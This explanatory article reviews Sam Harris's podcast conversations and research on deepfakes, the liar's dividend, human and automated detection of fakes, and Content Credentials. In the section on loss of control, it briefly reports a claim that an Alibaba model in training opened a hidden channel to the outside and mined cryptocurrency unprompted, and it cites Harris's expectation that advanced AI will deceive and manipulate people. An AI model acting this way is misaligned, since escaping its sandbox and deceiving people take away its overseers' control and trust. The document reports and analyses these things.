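# Sam Harris's Making Sense conversations on deepfakes, synthetic media and AI misinformation

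## Harris's two worries about AI and the idea of shared reality

Sam Harris is an American author and podcaster with a philosophy degree from Stanford and a PhD in neuroscience from UCLA (Making Sense podcast feed, 2023). Since 2020 he has argued on his podcast, *Making Sense*, that AI-made media could leave people unable to agree on basic facts. He worries about forged video and audio of real people, machine-written text, and the doubt that forgeries cast on genuine recordings. He treats this as separate from his older and better-known worry that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves and lose control of them. His main guest on synthetic media is Nina Schick, an author and adviser on generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request), who appeared in October 2020 and July 2023.

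Harris (2026) says in *More From Sam* that the podcast covers the mind, society, current events, moral philosophy and religion. It is funded by subscriptions and carries no advertising, which makes it hard to check because non-subscribers usually hear only the opening of a conversation. StationLM's *What Is Technology Doing to Us?* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one recent episode, covers only the 19 minutes that were free. Accounts of the two Schick conversations, and of one with the writer David Auerbach, also rest on machine-made transcripts of the free portions. These transcripts omit anything Harris or a guest conceded behind the paywall. They can also contain mistakes (StationLM's gives the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's name as "John Height"), so exact wording from these episodes deserves some caution.

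The episodes that matter most here, in order of date:

- October 2020, episode 220, *The Information Apocalypse*: Schick on the growth of misinformation and disinformation.
- 7 March 2023, episode 312, *The Trouble with AI*: the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on current AI and its long-term risks.
- 5 May 2023, *Making Sense of Social Media*, from the compilation series The Essential Sam Harris: extracts from older interviews, ending with Schick on deepfakes.
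- 15 May 2023, episode 319, *The Digital Multiverse*: Auerbach, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, on online networks and the "impossibility of fighting misinformation".
- 6 July 2023, episode 326, *AI & Information Integrity*: Schick again, on fake video, authentication and the generative AI business.
- 24 March 2026, episode 466, *What Is Technology Doing to Us?*: the Yale sociologist and physician Nicholas Christakis on communication technology and human cooperation.
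- 7 April 2026, episode 468, *More From Sam*: Harris on current events, including conspiracy-fuelled podcasts.
- 10 April 2026, episode 469, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*: Tristan Harris (no relation), co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, on the race to build AI.

### What counts as a deepfake

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered for any purpose, from making an old actor look young in a film to cloning a banker's voice for fraud. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. Misinformation is false information in general, and disinformation is false information that somebody spreads in order to deceive. Someone who forges a video and posts it is spreading disinformation, but a relative who believes the video and forwards it is spreading misinformation.

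Schick has used "deepfake" in two ways. In 2020 she used it for synthetic media that someone used to misinform, and called AI-made material with an innocent purpose just synthetic media. By 2023 she used it for media containing a person's synthesised face or voice. Some ordinary cases fit only one of these definitions. If a narrator licenses a clone of her own voice for an audiobook, the result is a deepfake only under the 2023 definition. If someone fabricates a photograph of an explosion, with nobody in the frame, to frighten investors, it is a deepfake only under the 2020 definition.

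Neither test is obviously the right one. The test of intent keeps "deepfake" as a word for wrongdoing, but nobody can determine intent from a file alone, and one clip can be satire on the account that made it and fraud on the account that copied it. The test of content is much easier to apply, but the word then no longer implies wrongdoing, so a rising count of deepfakes doesn't measure how much deception is going on. A good part of the rise could be advertising and dubbing.

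The change probably reflects how the technology had developed in between. By July 2023 Schick was running an advisory firm for generative AI, and Making Sense listed productivity gains and "generative design" among that episode's topics, alongside fake video. Terms that defined the technique's best-known product as deceptive would have been awkward in that conversation. Two months earlier, the blurb for The Essential Sam Harris had already used the phrase "might be weaponized" about deepfakes, which implies that some of them are harmless.

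### Shared reality and who produces it

In the 2020 conversation, Harris feared that people who disagree were losing the ability to converge on a common picture of what is happening, which they still need. This shared reality consists of the basic facts that political opponents both accept. Two parties can fight bitterly over what to do about unemployment and still have a shared reality, as long as they agree on the unemployment rate.

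The argument starts from the premise that a society can act together only if its members accept some of the same facts. Hardly anyone witnesses those facts, so people rely on recordings and reports. Synthetic media lets almost anybody fake these cheaply, and once the public knows this, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. People should therefore agree on fewer facts as the tools improve. The weakest step is the assumption that more fakes will change what people believe, because it ignores everyone whose job is to check recordings and reports.

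Episode 350 was mainly about *The Constitution of Knowledge*, a book by the journalist Jonathan Rauch. According to Summify's *Sharing Reality*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, Rauch uses the book's title as a name for the norms and institutions that anchor a liberal society to a common understanding of reality. He centres his account on the people who work by those norms, whom he calls the "reality-based community" and places in universities, mainstream news organisations, the law and government. They use structured disagreement, in which a claim survives because people with different views have tried to find the error in it and failed. Rauch thinks the familiar "marketplace of ideas" is too simple, since open competition between claims produces little knowledge without rules about who checks what, and how.

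Rauch says the system needs free thought, a discipline of fact, and diversity of viewpoint. He thinks universities in particular have let diversity of viewpoint lapse, so contentious ideas pass for settled ones because nobody in the room objects. The system also needs specialists to keep to the norms and the public to trust them enough to accept the results. Josh Szeps, a journalist who joined the conversation, added that proper fact-checking is slow and expensive, and that outsiders rarely see how much of it there is.

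On Rauch's account, the damage a forged video does depends on whether institutions check it and whether the public trusts them. If a video appears to show a minister taking a bribe, an editor will want a second source and a court will want to know who filmed it. If they do this work and the public believes them, the forgery is a nuisance. It becomes dangerous when it reaches people without these checks, or when people no longer trust the editors' and courts' conclusions. People who have stopped listening to editors and courts can easily be misled even without a forgery.

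Harris's own complaints in 2026 bear this out. In StationLM's *More From Sam* (2026), the transcript of episode 468, he attacks Joe Rogan and other popular podcasters for an addiction to conspiracy thinking that he calls "the pornography of doubt", and ranks it first among American society's problems. The misinformation he describes comes from people, and he used AI to check some of it. He gave ChatGPT claims that the podcaster Bret Weinstein had made on Rogan's show, including that Covid vaccines killed 17 million people, and it returned a long list of errors. Harris says he sent Rogan the link, but Rogan was not interested and went on believing Weinstein.

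One anecdote from an interested party proves little, but this one counts against any argument that better fakes are the main cause of the trouble. A fast and nearly free fact-check was available, and it failed because the recipient did not want it. Harris grants in the same episode that institutions have become politicised and are partly to blame for losing credibility. His remedy, which is close to Rauch's, is better science, better journalism and serious efforts to hold institutions to account.

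Harris also raised a hopeful possibility when he talked to Christakis in March 2026. He wondered whether "AI slop", the flood of cheap machine-made content, might partly solve the problem it creates. If the first question about every video is whether it is real, people may stop caring what unvetted channels show them. Christakis expected something similar. In the StationLM transcript, he predicts a return to reputable sources and says that people may pay more for reliability, refusing to believe a story until they read it in *The Economist*. He had been fooled by synthetic images himself. Because he liked baby elephants, an algorithm first showed him what he took to be genuine photographs, then invented scenes of crocodile attacks and animal rescues, which he initially believed.

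The mechanism is plausible and would restore the checkers to something like their old position, though perhaps only for people who pay. Rauch's system depends on the broad public trusting the checking. If subscribers hold one picture of events while everyone else holds several, or none, the country has not recovered a shared reality. Christakis himself expects recovery from the past decade's communication technology to take half a generation.

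### Loss of control and misuse

In episode 326, Harris sorted the dangers of AI into two groups. The first is existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. For Harris, this is chiefly the risk of losing control of advanced AI that pursues aims people did not intend and can no longer stop. The second group covers threats to information integrity, hacking and other malicious uses of narrow AI, which is AI built for particular tasks. He called these problems enormous, even if they are not existential. In an interview on another podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post as *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, Harris also said that he could not call himself optimistic about AI and was worried on two counts.

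Both kinds of danger had come up in episode 312, four months earlier. According to the Making Sense description, Russell, Marcus and Harris discussed "a possible misinformation apocalypse" and "digital provenance" (records of where a piece of media came from), along with the control problem, emergent goals and the prospects of slowing or stopping AI progress.

The two groups differ first in cause. Misuse requires a person who wants to deceive or steal and a machine that does what that person asks, whereas loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Harris restated his reasoning about loss of control in an April 2026 conversation, transcribed in StationLM's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026). He holds that intelligence does not depend on the material it runs on, so people will eventually build real intelligence in machines and should then expect deception, manipulation and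 goals that nobody foresaw. Speed alone might be enough to cause a loss of control. A mind no smarter than a human one but a million times faster would have the equivalent of two weeks to think between sentences in a conversation.

The two worries also differ in timing, since forgery and fraud need no further breakthrough, while loss of control needs much more capable systems. Sam Harris used this difference to order a discussion with Tristan Harris, asking him what to expect in the next year or two, setting aside alignment (the problem of giving AI the aims people intend) unless superintelligence was due within twelve months. But he does not think loss of control is less serious because it is further off. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed because progress had suddenly sped up, Sam Harris considered that reason a non sequitur, since the problem had existed all along, however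 far off the machines were.

The remedies for the two worries hardly overlap. A camera that signs every recording would help a newsroom but would not restrain an AI with its own aims. An AI that does exactly what its user wants will still forge a video if the user wants one. Sam Harris made a similar point to Tristan Harris, saying that even "perfectly aligned" technology would bring unemployment, concentrated wealth and trouble with deepfakes on social media. By then, his category of nearer dangers had broadened slightly, from malicious uses in 2023 to "unintended but foreseeable consequences" in 2026, which also include harm nobody intended.

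The line between the groups is not entirely clean. In 2023 Sam Harris classed hacking as human misuse, but in episode 469 Tristan Harris described a model in training at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a hidden channel to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. If that account is right, breaking into or out of computer systems belongs in both groups, depending on who or what started it. Disinformation could also belong in both, since Sam Harris expects machines with their own goals to deceive and manipulate people, and they could use synthetic media to do so at scale. His division works well for sorting particular incidents by cause, but less well for sorting whole topics.

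Sam Harris calls misuse enormous even though humanity would survive it, and his complaint about conspiracy thinking in episode 468 suggests why. His main objection is that it prevents people from solving real problems. A public that cannot agree on what happened cannot agree on what to do about a pandemic, a war or AI. Tristan Harris's first proposal for avoiding disaster was "common knowledge", in which everyone knows the dangers of AI and knows that everyone else knows them. He wanted the leaders of the United States and China to be aware of cases like the one at Alibaba, and thought they would then change course even without a treaty. That plan relies on people believing the same reports about the same events. If Sam Harris is right about shared reality, misuse, the lesser of his two worries, could leave people unable to deal with the greater one.

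## Fake evidence and the denial of real evidence

Harris and Schick made the case about forged recordings in episode 220, which Making Sense released on 17 October 2020, less than three weeks before a US presidential election. Their argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. Convincing fake video and audio of real people are becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to make.
2. Viewers and listeners cannot tell these fakes from genuine recordings.
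3. A forger can therefore frame anybody for something that never happened.
4. Anybody caught on a genuine recording can likewise say that it is fake.
5. Recordings therefore stop settling disputes about what happened.

In the conversation, *The Irishman* serves as an example of how quickly the price of altering video was falling. Martin Scorsese's effects team made actors in their seventies look decades younger in the 2019 film. That required a studio's budget, but soon after the release a YouTuber posted a version of the same scenes made with free face-swapping software. Voice cloning has become cheaper too, and the software can copy politicians' voices from the hours of their speech available online. Harris illustrates the denial of real evidence with the *Access Hollywood* tape, a 2005 recording of Donald Trump boasting about groping women. Trump admitted the words were his and apologised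 when the tape came out in October 2016, but Harris argues that he could have called it a fake if deepfakes had been widespread.

Neither speaker names this tactic in the free portion of the episode. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) had called its benefit to a guilty person the "liar's dividend". They thought the dividend would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, because a sceptical audience is more likely to doubt a real recording. If so, warnings about deepfakes, including Harris and Schick's, could help liars dismiss real evidence.

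Harris himself adds that society may come to need reliable lie detection. If no recording can show whether a minister took a bribe, the remaining option is to ask the minister and measure whether the answer is honest. Chesney and Citron foresaw a different response to the same problem, an "alibi service" that logs a person's whole life so that they can disprove a forgery, with a severe loss of privacy. Lie detection tests only sincerity, so someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood would pass, and people could forge or deny the readout too.

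Harris also thinks the purpose of disinformation is to make people give up on being informed at all, which goes further than planting a false belief. Someone who has concluded that everything is probably fake doesn't have to be convinced of a particular lie.

### Russian operations without deepfakes

Much of the episode's evidence comes from Russian operations that didn't use generative AI. In the 1980s Soviet intelligence spread the story that the US military had created the AIDS virus. A 1987 State Department report traced it to an anonymous letter in an Indian newspaper, and in 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, Yevgeny Primakov, acknowledged the KGB's part in it. The Facebook groups that Russians ran while posing as Americans are also well documented. In 2019 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company behind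 them, had targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. The episode also cites a New York protest with fake organisers. The US indictment of the company describes two rallies in the city on 12 November 2016, one supporting Trump and one opposing him, both arranged by staff with false American identities.

The operations were real, and they show that a patient state that understands other people's grievances can accomplish a lot with a letter or a Facebook page. They aren't evidence that deepfakes would have worked better. It is also unclear from the records how many minds the operations changed, since many of the people who marched against Trump that day presumably already disliked him.

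Chesney and Citron give a better example of what a fake recording might add. The same Russian company also tried to start panics by inventing a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story went far, because there was no evidence for it and the facts were easy to check. Chesney and Citron ask what would have happened if the Ebola story had come with fake audio of the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calling for a cover-up. The audio would have supplied the missing evidence, although a reporter could still have checked the story by calling Atlanta's hospitals.

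### How well people spot fakes

In most experiments, people label a mixture of real and AI-made items, so guessing would score about 50%. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) tested 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production on 36 silent clips of around ten seconds, half of them real. They labelled 60% of the clips correctly. They identified 79% of the clips made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description, which is worse than guessing. Each technique relied mainly on a different model, so the gap may be due more to Veo 3 than to the technique.

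Participants also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, including about half of the real nature footage. They identified 57% of the AI clips as AI, so they answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. These averages don't support the general bias toward assuming that footage is synthetic that Sarfraz and colleagues describe. But if people doubt a third of genuine footage when nobody has denied it, a false denial starts with some advantage.

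In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested whether 172 people aged 18 to 30 could tell AI-generated faces and voices from real ones. Participants practised on labelled examples, then judged 40 faces and 40 voice clips. They did a little better than chance at both tasks, but the researchers found no sign that people who were good with faces were also good with voices. Participants' confidence tracked their accuracy for faces but not for voices, so feeling sure that a voice on the phone is genuine is very weak evidence that it is. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

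Overconfidence may also help fakes spread. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which tested people on clips from Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney, links overconfidence in spotting AI video to a greater willingness to share it. Fake still images may be harder than fake videos for people to spot unaided. In *Is this real?*, people beat a detection algorithm on deepfake videos but tended to accept deepfake images as real.

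"Cannot tell" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it is about right for the best text-to-video clips, which came from a 2025 model. The experiments make fakes easier to spot than in ordinary life by telling people to look for them, which somebody scrolling through a feed is not doing. But they also make fakes harder to spot by removing the source and the surrounding story, which people rely on heavily.

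In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) analysed responses to a fake recording from Sudan's civil war. In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter posted AI-made audio in which the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to order an attack on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's motives or reputation. Some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general seemed to say. Popular comments on one post are a poor sample of a country's opinion. Still, people who reject a fake because they distrust the person who posted it would presumably also reject a genuine recording from the same person.

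### Framing someone, with and without a warning

Whether a deepfake can frame someone depends on what viewers conclude from it and whether they drop that conclusion once they learn the video is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed an actor as a local official admitting to a bribe, then made a deepfake of the same scene by swapping in another man's face. A later experiment used a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some read that the video they would see was a deepfake, and some read no warning. The specific warning was false when the video was real. The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

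| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

Without a warning, the fakes did about as much damage as the genuine confessions. The specific warning helped, but roughly half the viewers still relied on a video they had been told was fake. In the bribe experiment, only about 10% of a comparison group, who saw the scene with the incriminating words drowned out, reached the same verdict. Even among viewers who said they believed the warning, 45% to 54% still relied on the video, depending on the experiment.

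Clark and Lewandowsky admit that the set-up may explain some of this. The official was fictional, so there was no fact about his guilt outside the story, and people may have treated the deepfake as part of the plot. The groups in the conditions shown here were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A forger can thus incriminate someone without imitating them. Warned viewers thought the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had read only the briefing. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning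 and the convictions together removed only about half of the effect seen in unwarned viewers who heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

One explanation Spearing and colleagues offer is that a retraction leaves a gap in the story, because if the politician didn't hit the victim, viewers don't know who did. A real politician would usually have an alibi, a lawyer and a press office to help fill that gap, so the experiments probably overstate how long a fake accusation continues to influence people after it is exposed.

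The harm seems to fade for politicians whom people may already have opinions about. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the footage but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling had gone by the end of the week, though. That recovery is less help to a politician targeted two days before a vote than to one targeted well before it.

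### Does crying fake work?

The most direct test of the liar's dividend comes from Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024). *The Liar's Dividend* reports five survey experiments they ran with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In the main experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was fake. In one version of the claim, the politician said that nobody can know what is true these days. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

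When people had read about the scandal, lying about it raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if the lie appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 if it attacked opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of readers said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% after a false claim. Lying also won over some voters from the other party.

Dismissing a real scandal as fake mostly failed when people had watched it on video. Two experiments tested both versions of the claim against video, and only one of the four results showed a clear gain. In November 2022, attacking opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Saying that nobody can tell what is real, which is closest to what Harris imagined Trump doing with the tape, had no clear effect against video in either experiment. Up to 2022, then, a recording was still much harder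 to deny successfully than a written report.

The text result has less to do with deepfakes than the name suggests, because politicians have always been able to call a newspaper story false. Schiff and colleagues, again using written scandals, compared claiming misinformation with simply denying the story. Claiming misinformation worked only slightly better, and the difference could have been chance. They note that this might mean liars today gain no more than earlier liars did, or that an atmosphere of suspicion now helps plain denials too.

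The reassuring video result warrants caution. The one success came in the later experiment, when only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the earlier one. Rising awareness may explain it, but the experiment also followed the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. More importantly, the data predate models such as Veo 3, and a claim of fakery that sounded far-fetched in 2022 sounds much more plausible now.

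Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar but uneven effect. Their false warning cut the share of people who judged the official guilty from a real video by 24 percentage points, but it made little difference for the influencer. The warning appeared to come from a platform, which has less obvious reason to lie than the accused. Their general warning also supports Chesney and Citron's prediction about public education. It made people less sure that the official was guilty, though not noticeably more likely to call the real bribe video a deepfake.

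This is also the best support here for Harris's idea that disinformation wears down the commitment to being informed, since people discounted evidence without deciding that it was false. Schiff and colleagues also looked for a wider effect, but found that a single false claim of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. However, only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no such claim trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall, and one exposure cannot show the effect of years of repeated exposure.

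### Old-fashioned deception and what deepfakes add

Sceptics accept that people fall for fakes but deny that AI makes much difference. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They estimated that an editor or voice actor could have produced something similar to the rest without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that false stories were never in short supply. They said these stories have limited influence because few people want them, and that cheaper production does not change this. Gillian Murphy, who studies false memories, said her deepfake experiment did not show a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with existing kinds of misinformation, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing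 enough to create false memories*.

Cases from before and after the arrival of good generators fit this view. Chesney and Citron open their article with a crude forgery from 2018, a photograph altered to show Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution instead of a paper target. Many people believed it, although the original was easy to find and journalists quickly exposed the fake. Mohamed found that most disinformation in wartime Sudan was either invented text or genuine material taken out of context.

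A few hundred dollars is still a barrier to someone who wants a thousand fakes, or one within the hour. Some fakes also need to imitate a particular person convincingly. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. This was close to the last-minute forgery that Chesney and Citron had warned of, and a hired impersonator would have struggled to match it. Connolly won by a landslide. The evidence so far supports the sceptics on election outcomes, though a close election would be a harder test.

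Their argument is weaker against false denials, because a catalogue of deepfakes leaves out cases in which someone called a genuine recording fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men. The recording was authentic, and 91% of the popular comments that Mohamed studied rejected his claim, many of them because the overlapping voices and private jokes seemed beyond what AI could do at the time. That reasoning is less convincing now. In September 2025 Trump said that a video of a bag being thrown from a White House window was probably AI, after his own staff had said it showed maintenance work. He added that he might have to blame AI if something really bad happened, which came close to stating Harris's 2020 hypothetical as a plan.

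A denial can also help the person who makes it, even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which deals with cases before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned his voice. The judges may well reject this claim, but it can still delay the trial, force both sides to pay for experts and give the commander's supporters something to repeat. Survey experiments that test whether people change their minds don't measure these effects. Hardly any of the commenters believed Ardol, but in court the prosecution might still have had to pay an expert to disprove his claim.

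## Detecting fakes or proving where a recording came from

A newsroom that doubts a recording can examine the file for signs that AI made it (detection). It can also look for a trustworthy record of where the file came from (provenance). In episode 220, Harris and Schick described detection as an arms race in which detectors and generators each improve in response to the other.

A detector is usually a neural network that developers train on real and fake media until it picks up the traces that generators leave, such as a faint blur where a swapped face meets the neck. But anyone building a generator can test its output on the same detector and keep adjusting the generator until the traces disappear. Developers built this kind of testing into the training of one early family of image generators, called generative adversarial networks, by pairing each generator with a second network that tried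 to tell its output from real photographs.

The company BitMind now runs this contest as a business. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes how outside participants compete for rewards, some supplying new fakes and others detectors, with fresh test material about every four hours. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On videos from generators that were not in an older version's training data, the newest version scored 0.936 and the older one 0.864. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, but the result is believable, and it suggests that detectors can keep up if somebody pays to retrain them continually.

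### Schick's objections to detection

The description of Harris's *AI & Information Integrity* (2023), episode 326, lists "authentication vs detection" among its topics. Schick favoured authentication, which means proving where a recording came from. She objected to detection on the grounds that no detector covers every model, that detectors give only a probability, and that nearly all content will soon be partly AI-made.

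There is a lot of evidence that no detector works on fakes from every generative model. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three freely available video detectors that had scored between 0.87 and 0.96 AUC on the datasets their developers used scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on this collection. The best commercial products labelled 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio correctly. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers used commercial detectors to settle some of the audio cases.

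Poor tuning explains part of the gap. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung raised a simple image detector's accuracy on the same collection to 81% by adjusting its training settings, nearly matching the best commercial product. Progress on video has been slower. BitMind's April 2026 version scored 0.82 AUC on the 2024 videos, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial detector of December 2024.

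Newer fakes are even harder to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of a single person speaking, and mixed them with 271 real ones. Six of the nine detectors they tried scored between 0.44 and 0.57, which is close to chance, and the best scored 0.70. The developers had trained all nine on an older collection of manipulated faces, so the test doesn't show how well the best detector anyone could build today would do. The result still supports Schick, since a newspaper can't know whether its detector was trained on output from the generator a forger used.

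### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

Schick's point about probability matters most when someone has to act on a detector's result. The detector gives each file a score, and its operator picks the score above which a file counts as fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 detectors on 100 difficult images and found that some ranked fakes above real images quite well but gave poor verdicts at the standard cut-off. They also point out that accuracy can be misleading. A program that called every image fake would score 79%, because 79 of the images were fake.

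On the internet at large, by contrast, genuine videos usually outnumber deepfakes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine videos. The table applies these rates to an invented social media feed, where one video in a thousand is a deepfake, and to an invented fact-checking desk, where half are.

| | Social media feed | Fact-checking desk |
|---|---|---|
| Videos checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
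| Deepfakes among them | 1,000 | 500 |
| Deepfakes flagged | 950 | 475 |
| Genuine videos flagged | 19,980 | 10 |
| Share of flagged videos that are deepfakes | 4.5% | 97.9% |

About 21 of every 22 flags on the feed are wrong because there are so many genuine videos to flag by mistake. The same software is very useful at the desk, where people send in only what already looks suspicious.

Real detectors do worse than this invented one. Miyachi and Uys report that when they set their product to flag 1% of genuine videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes in the 2024 collection. On the invented feed, it would catch 240 deepfakes and raise 9,990 false alarms. A platform could not remove videos automatically with that many errors, but it could use the scores to decide which videos a person should review first.

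Schick's remaining objection would apply even to a perfect detector. If phones sharpen every photograph with AI and producers clean up every interview with it, "AI was used" is true of honest and dishonest files alike. Detectors are also less accurate on mixed files. Chandra and colleagues found that the accuracy of free detectors dropped by 31% on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. But an editor mainly wants to know whether AI changed the words of a speech, not whether it removed the hiss, and a detector that pointed to the altered seconds would still help with that.

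### How Content Credentials work

The main provenance system is Content Credentials, an open technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It attaches a signed history to a file in five steps:

1. **Capture.** A camera that supports the standard stores facts such as its model and the time along with the picture. An AI generator can do the same, noting that AI made the file.
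2. **Signing.** The device computes a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture. It then signs the hash and the facts with a secret key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.
3. **Recording edits.** Supporting software adds a new signed entry for changes such as a crop, and links it to the earlier entries.
4. **Checking.** A viewer's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.
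5. **Display.** A website or app shows a label that the viewer can open to read the history.

Such a record can be removed, although Schick said in episode 326 that it never can be. The signature reveals changes to the record, but the record is metadata stored alongside the picture in the file, and deleting it leaves the picture intact. In a test described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its credentials when the tester used the download button but lost them with a right-click and "Save as". A user's test in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* found credentials only on Sora videos downloaded without the visible watermark. According to the post, free websites will also erase such metadata for anyone.

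Social media platforms have removed it too. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a Sora video, confirmed that it carried credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the standard.

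Labels on their own do somewhat better, since a platform can read the credentials, add a label and then discard the data. Indicator's *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* audited 516 AI posts on five platforms and found that 169, about a third, were correctly labelled. A later Indicator audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, covered more than 200 AI images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

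An invisible watermark is closer to what Schick described, because the generator hides the signal in the picture itself. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would expand its use of Content Credentials and of SynthID, Google's watermark, and release a public checking tool. NewsGuard tested Google's chatbot Gemini on five of Google's own AI images after removing their watermarks, presumably the visible ones, and Gemini recognised all five. Five images is a very small sample, and an invisible watermark only identifies images from generators that add it. A camera's credentials can also help show that a recording is genuine when someone falsely claims it is fake.

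### Proof of origin and proof of truth

A valid signature shows which device or program produced a file and that any later changes were recorded. It does not show whether the scene was what it seemed to be, since someone can point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, or hire actors. A signed video of a politician may also show the politician lying. AI-generated footage can be used honestly, as in a documentary that labels its reconstruction of a real event.

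Credentials can help with genuine footage that has a false caption, if they show that a video said to be of an attack last night was recorded three years ago. They are no use against invented text that comes without a recording.

Even proof of origin depends on the signing device working properly. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken.

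### Putin announces a nuclear strike

Harris asked Schick to consider a hard case in which a video of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear strike goes viral and a newspaper has to decide what to do with it.

If the file carries no credentials, the newspaper has learned almost nothing, because most genuine video has none either or loses them when someone uploads it. A detector won't settle the matter, since Shykula and colleagues found that detectors performed at about chance on clips much like this one. Commercial generators may block such a clip (the researchers left official statements out of their commercial tests because of the platforms' restrictions), but a forger can run a freely downloadable model instead.

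The remaining option is to check the video through reporting. The labellers for Deepfake-Eval-2024 searched for the original of each clip, judged whether its source was trustworthy, compared it with full-length versions and only then looked for oddities such as lips out of sync with the voice. If all that failed, they marked the item "unknown". The newspaper can do the same, check whether the Kremlin and Russian state television have carried the speech, and ask governments with early-warning satellites whether they have seen a launch. Until it has answers, it can report that the video is circulating and that nobody has confirmed it.

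This would probably work within hours, because a nuclear strike leaves plenty of evidence outside the video. The danger is what frightened people or governments do before then. A leaked recording of Putin discussing a strike in private would be harder to check, because satellites can't confirm a conversation and the Kremlin would deny it whether or not it was real.

Credentials would be more useful here if the Kremlin routinely signed its official videos, because an unsigned one would then stand out. But a government that likes to be able to deny things has little reason to start doing so.

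### New gatekeepers

Harris also worried that authentication would create new gatekeepers. If people trusted only pictures from Getty Images or an iPhone, a few companies would decide whose evidence counts. Schick's answer relies on an open standard, which any camera or software maker can build into its products.

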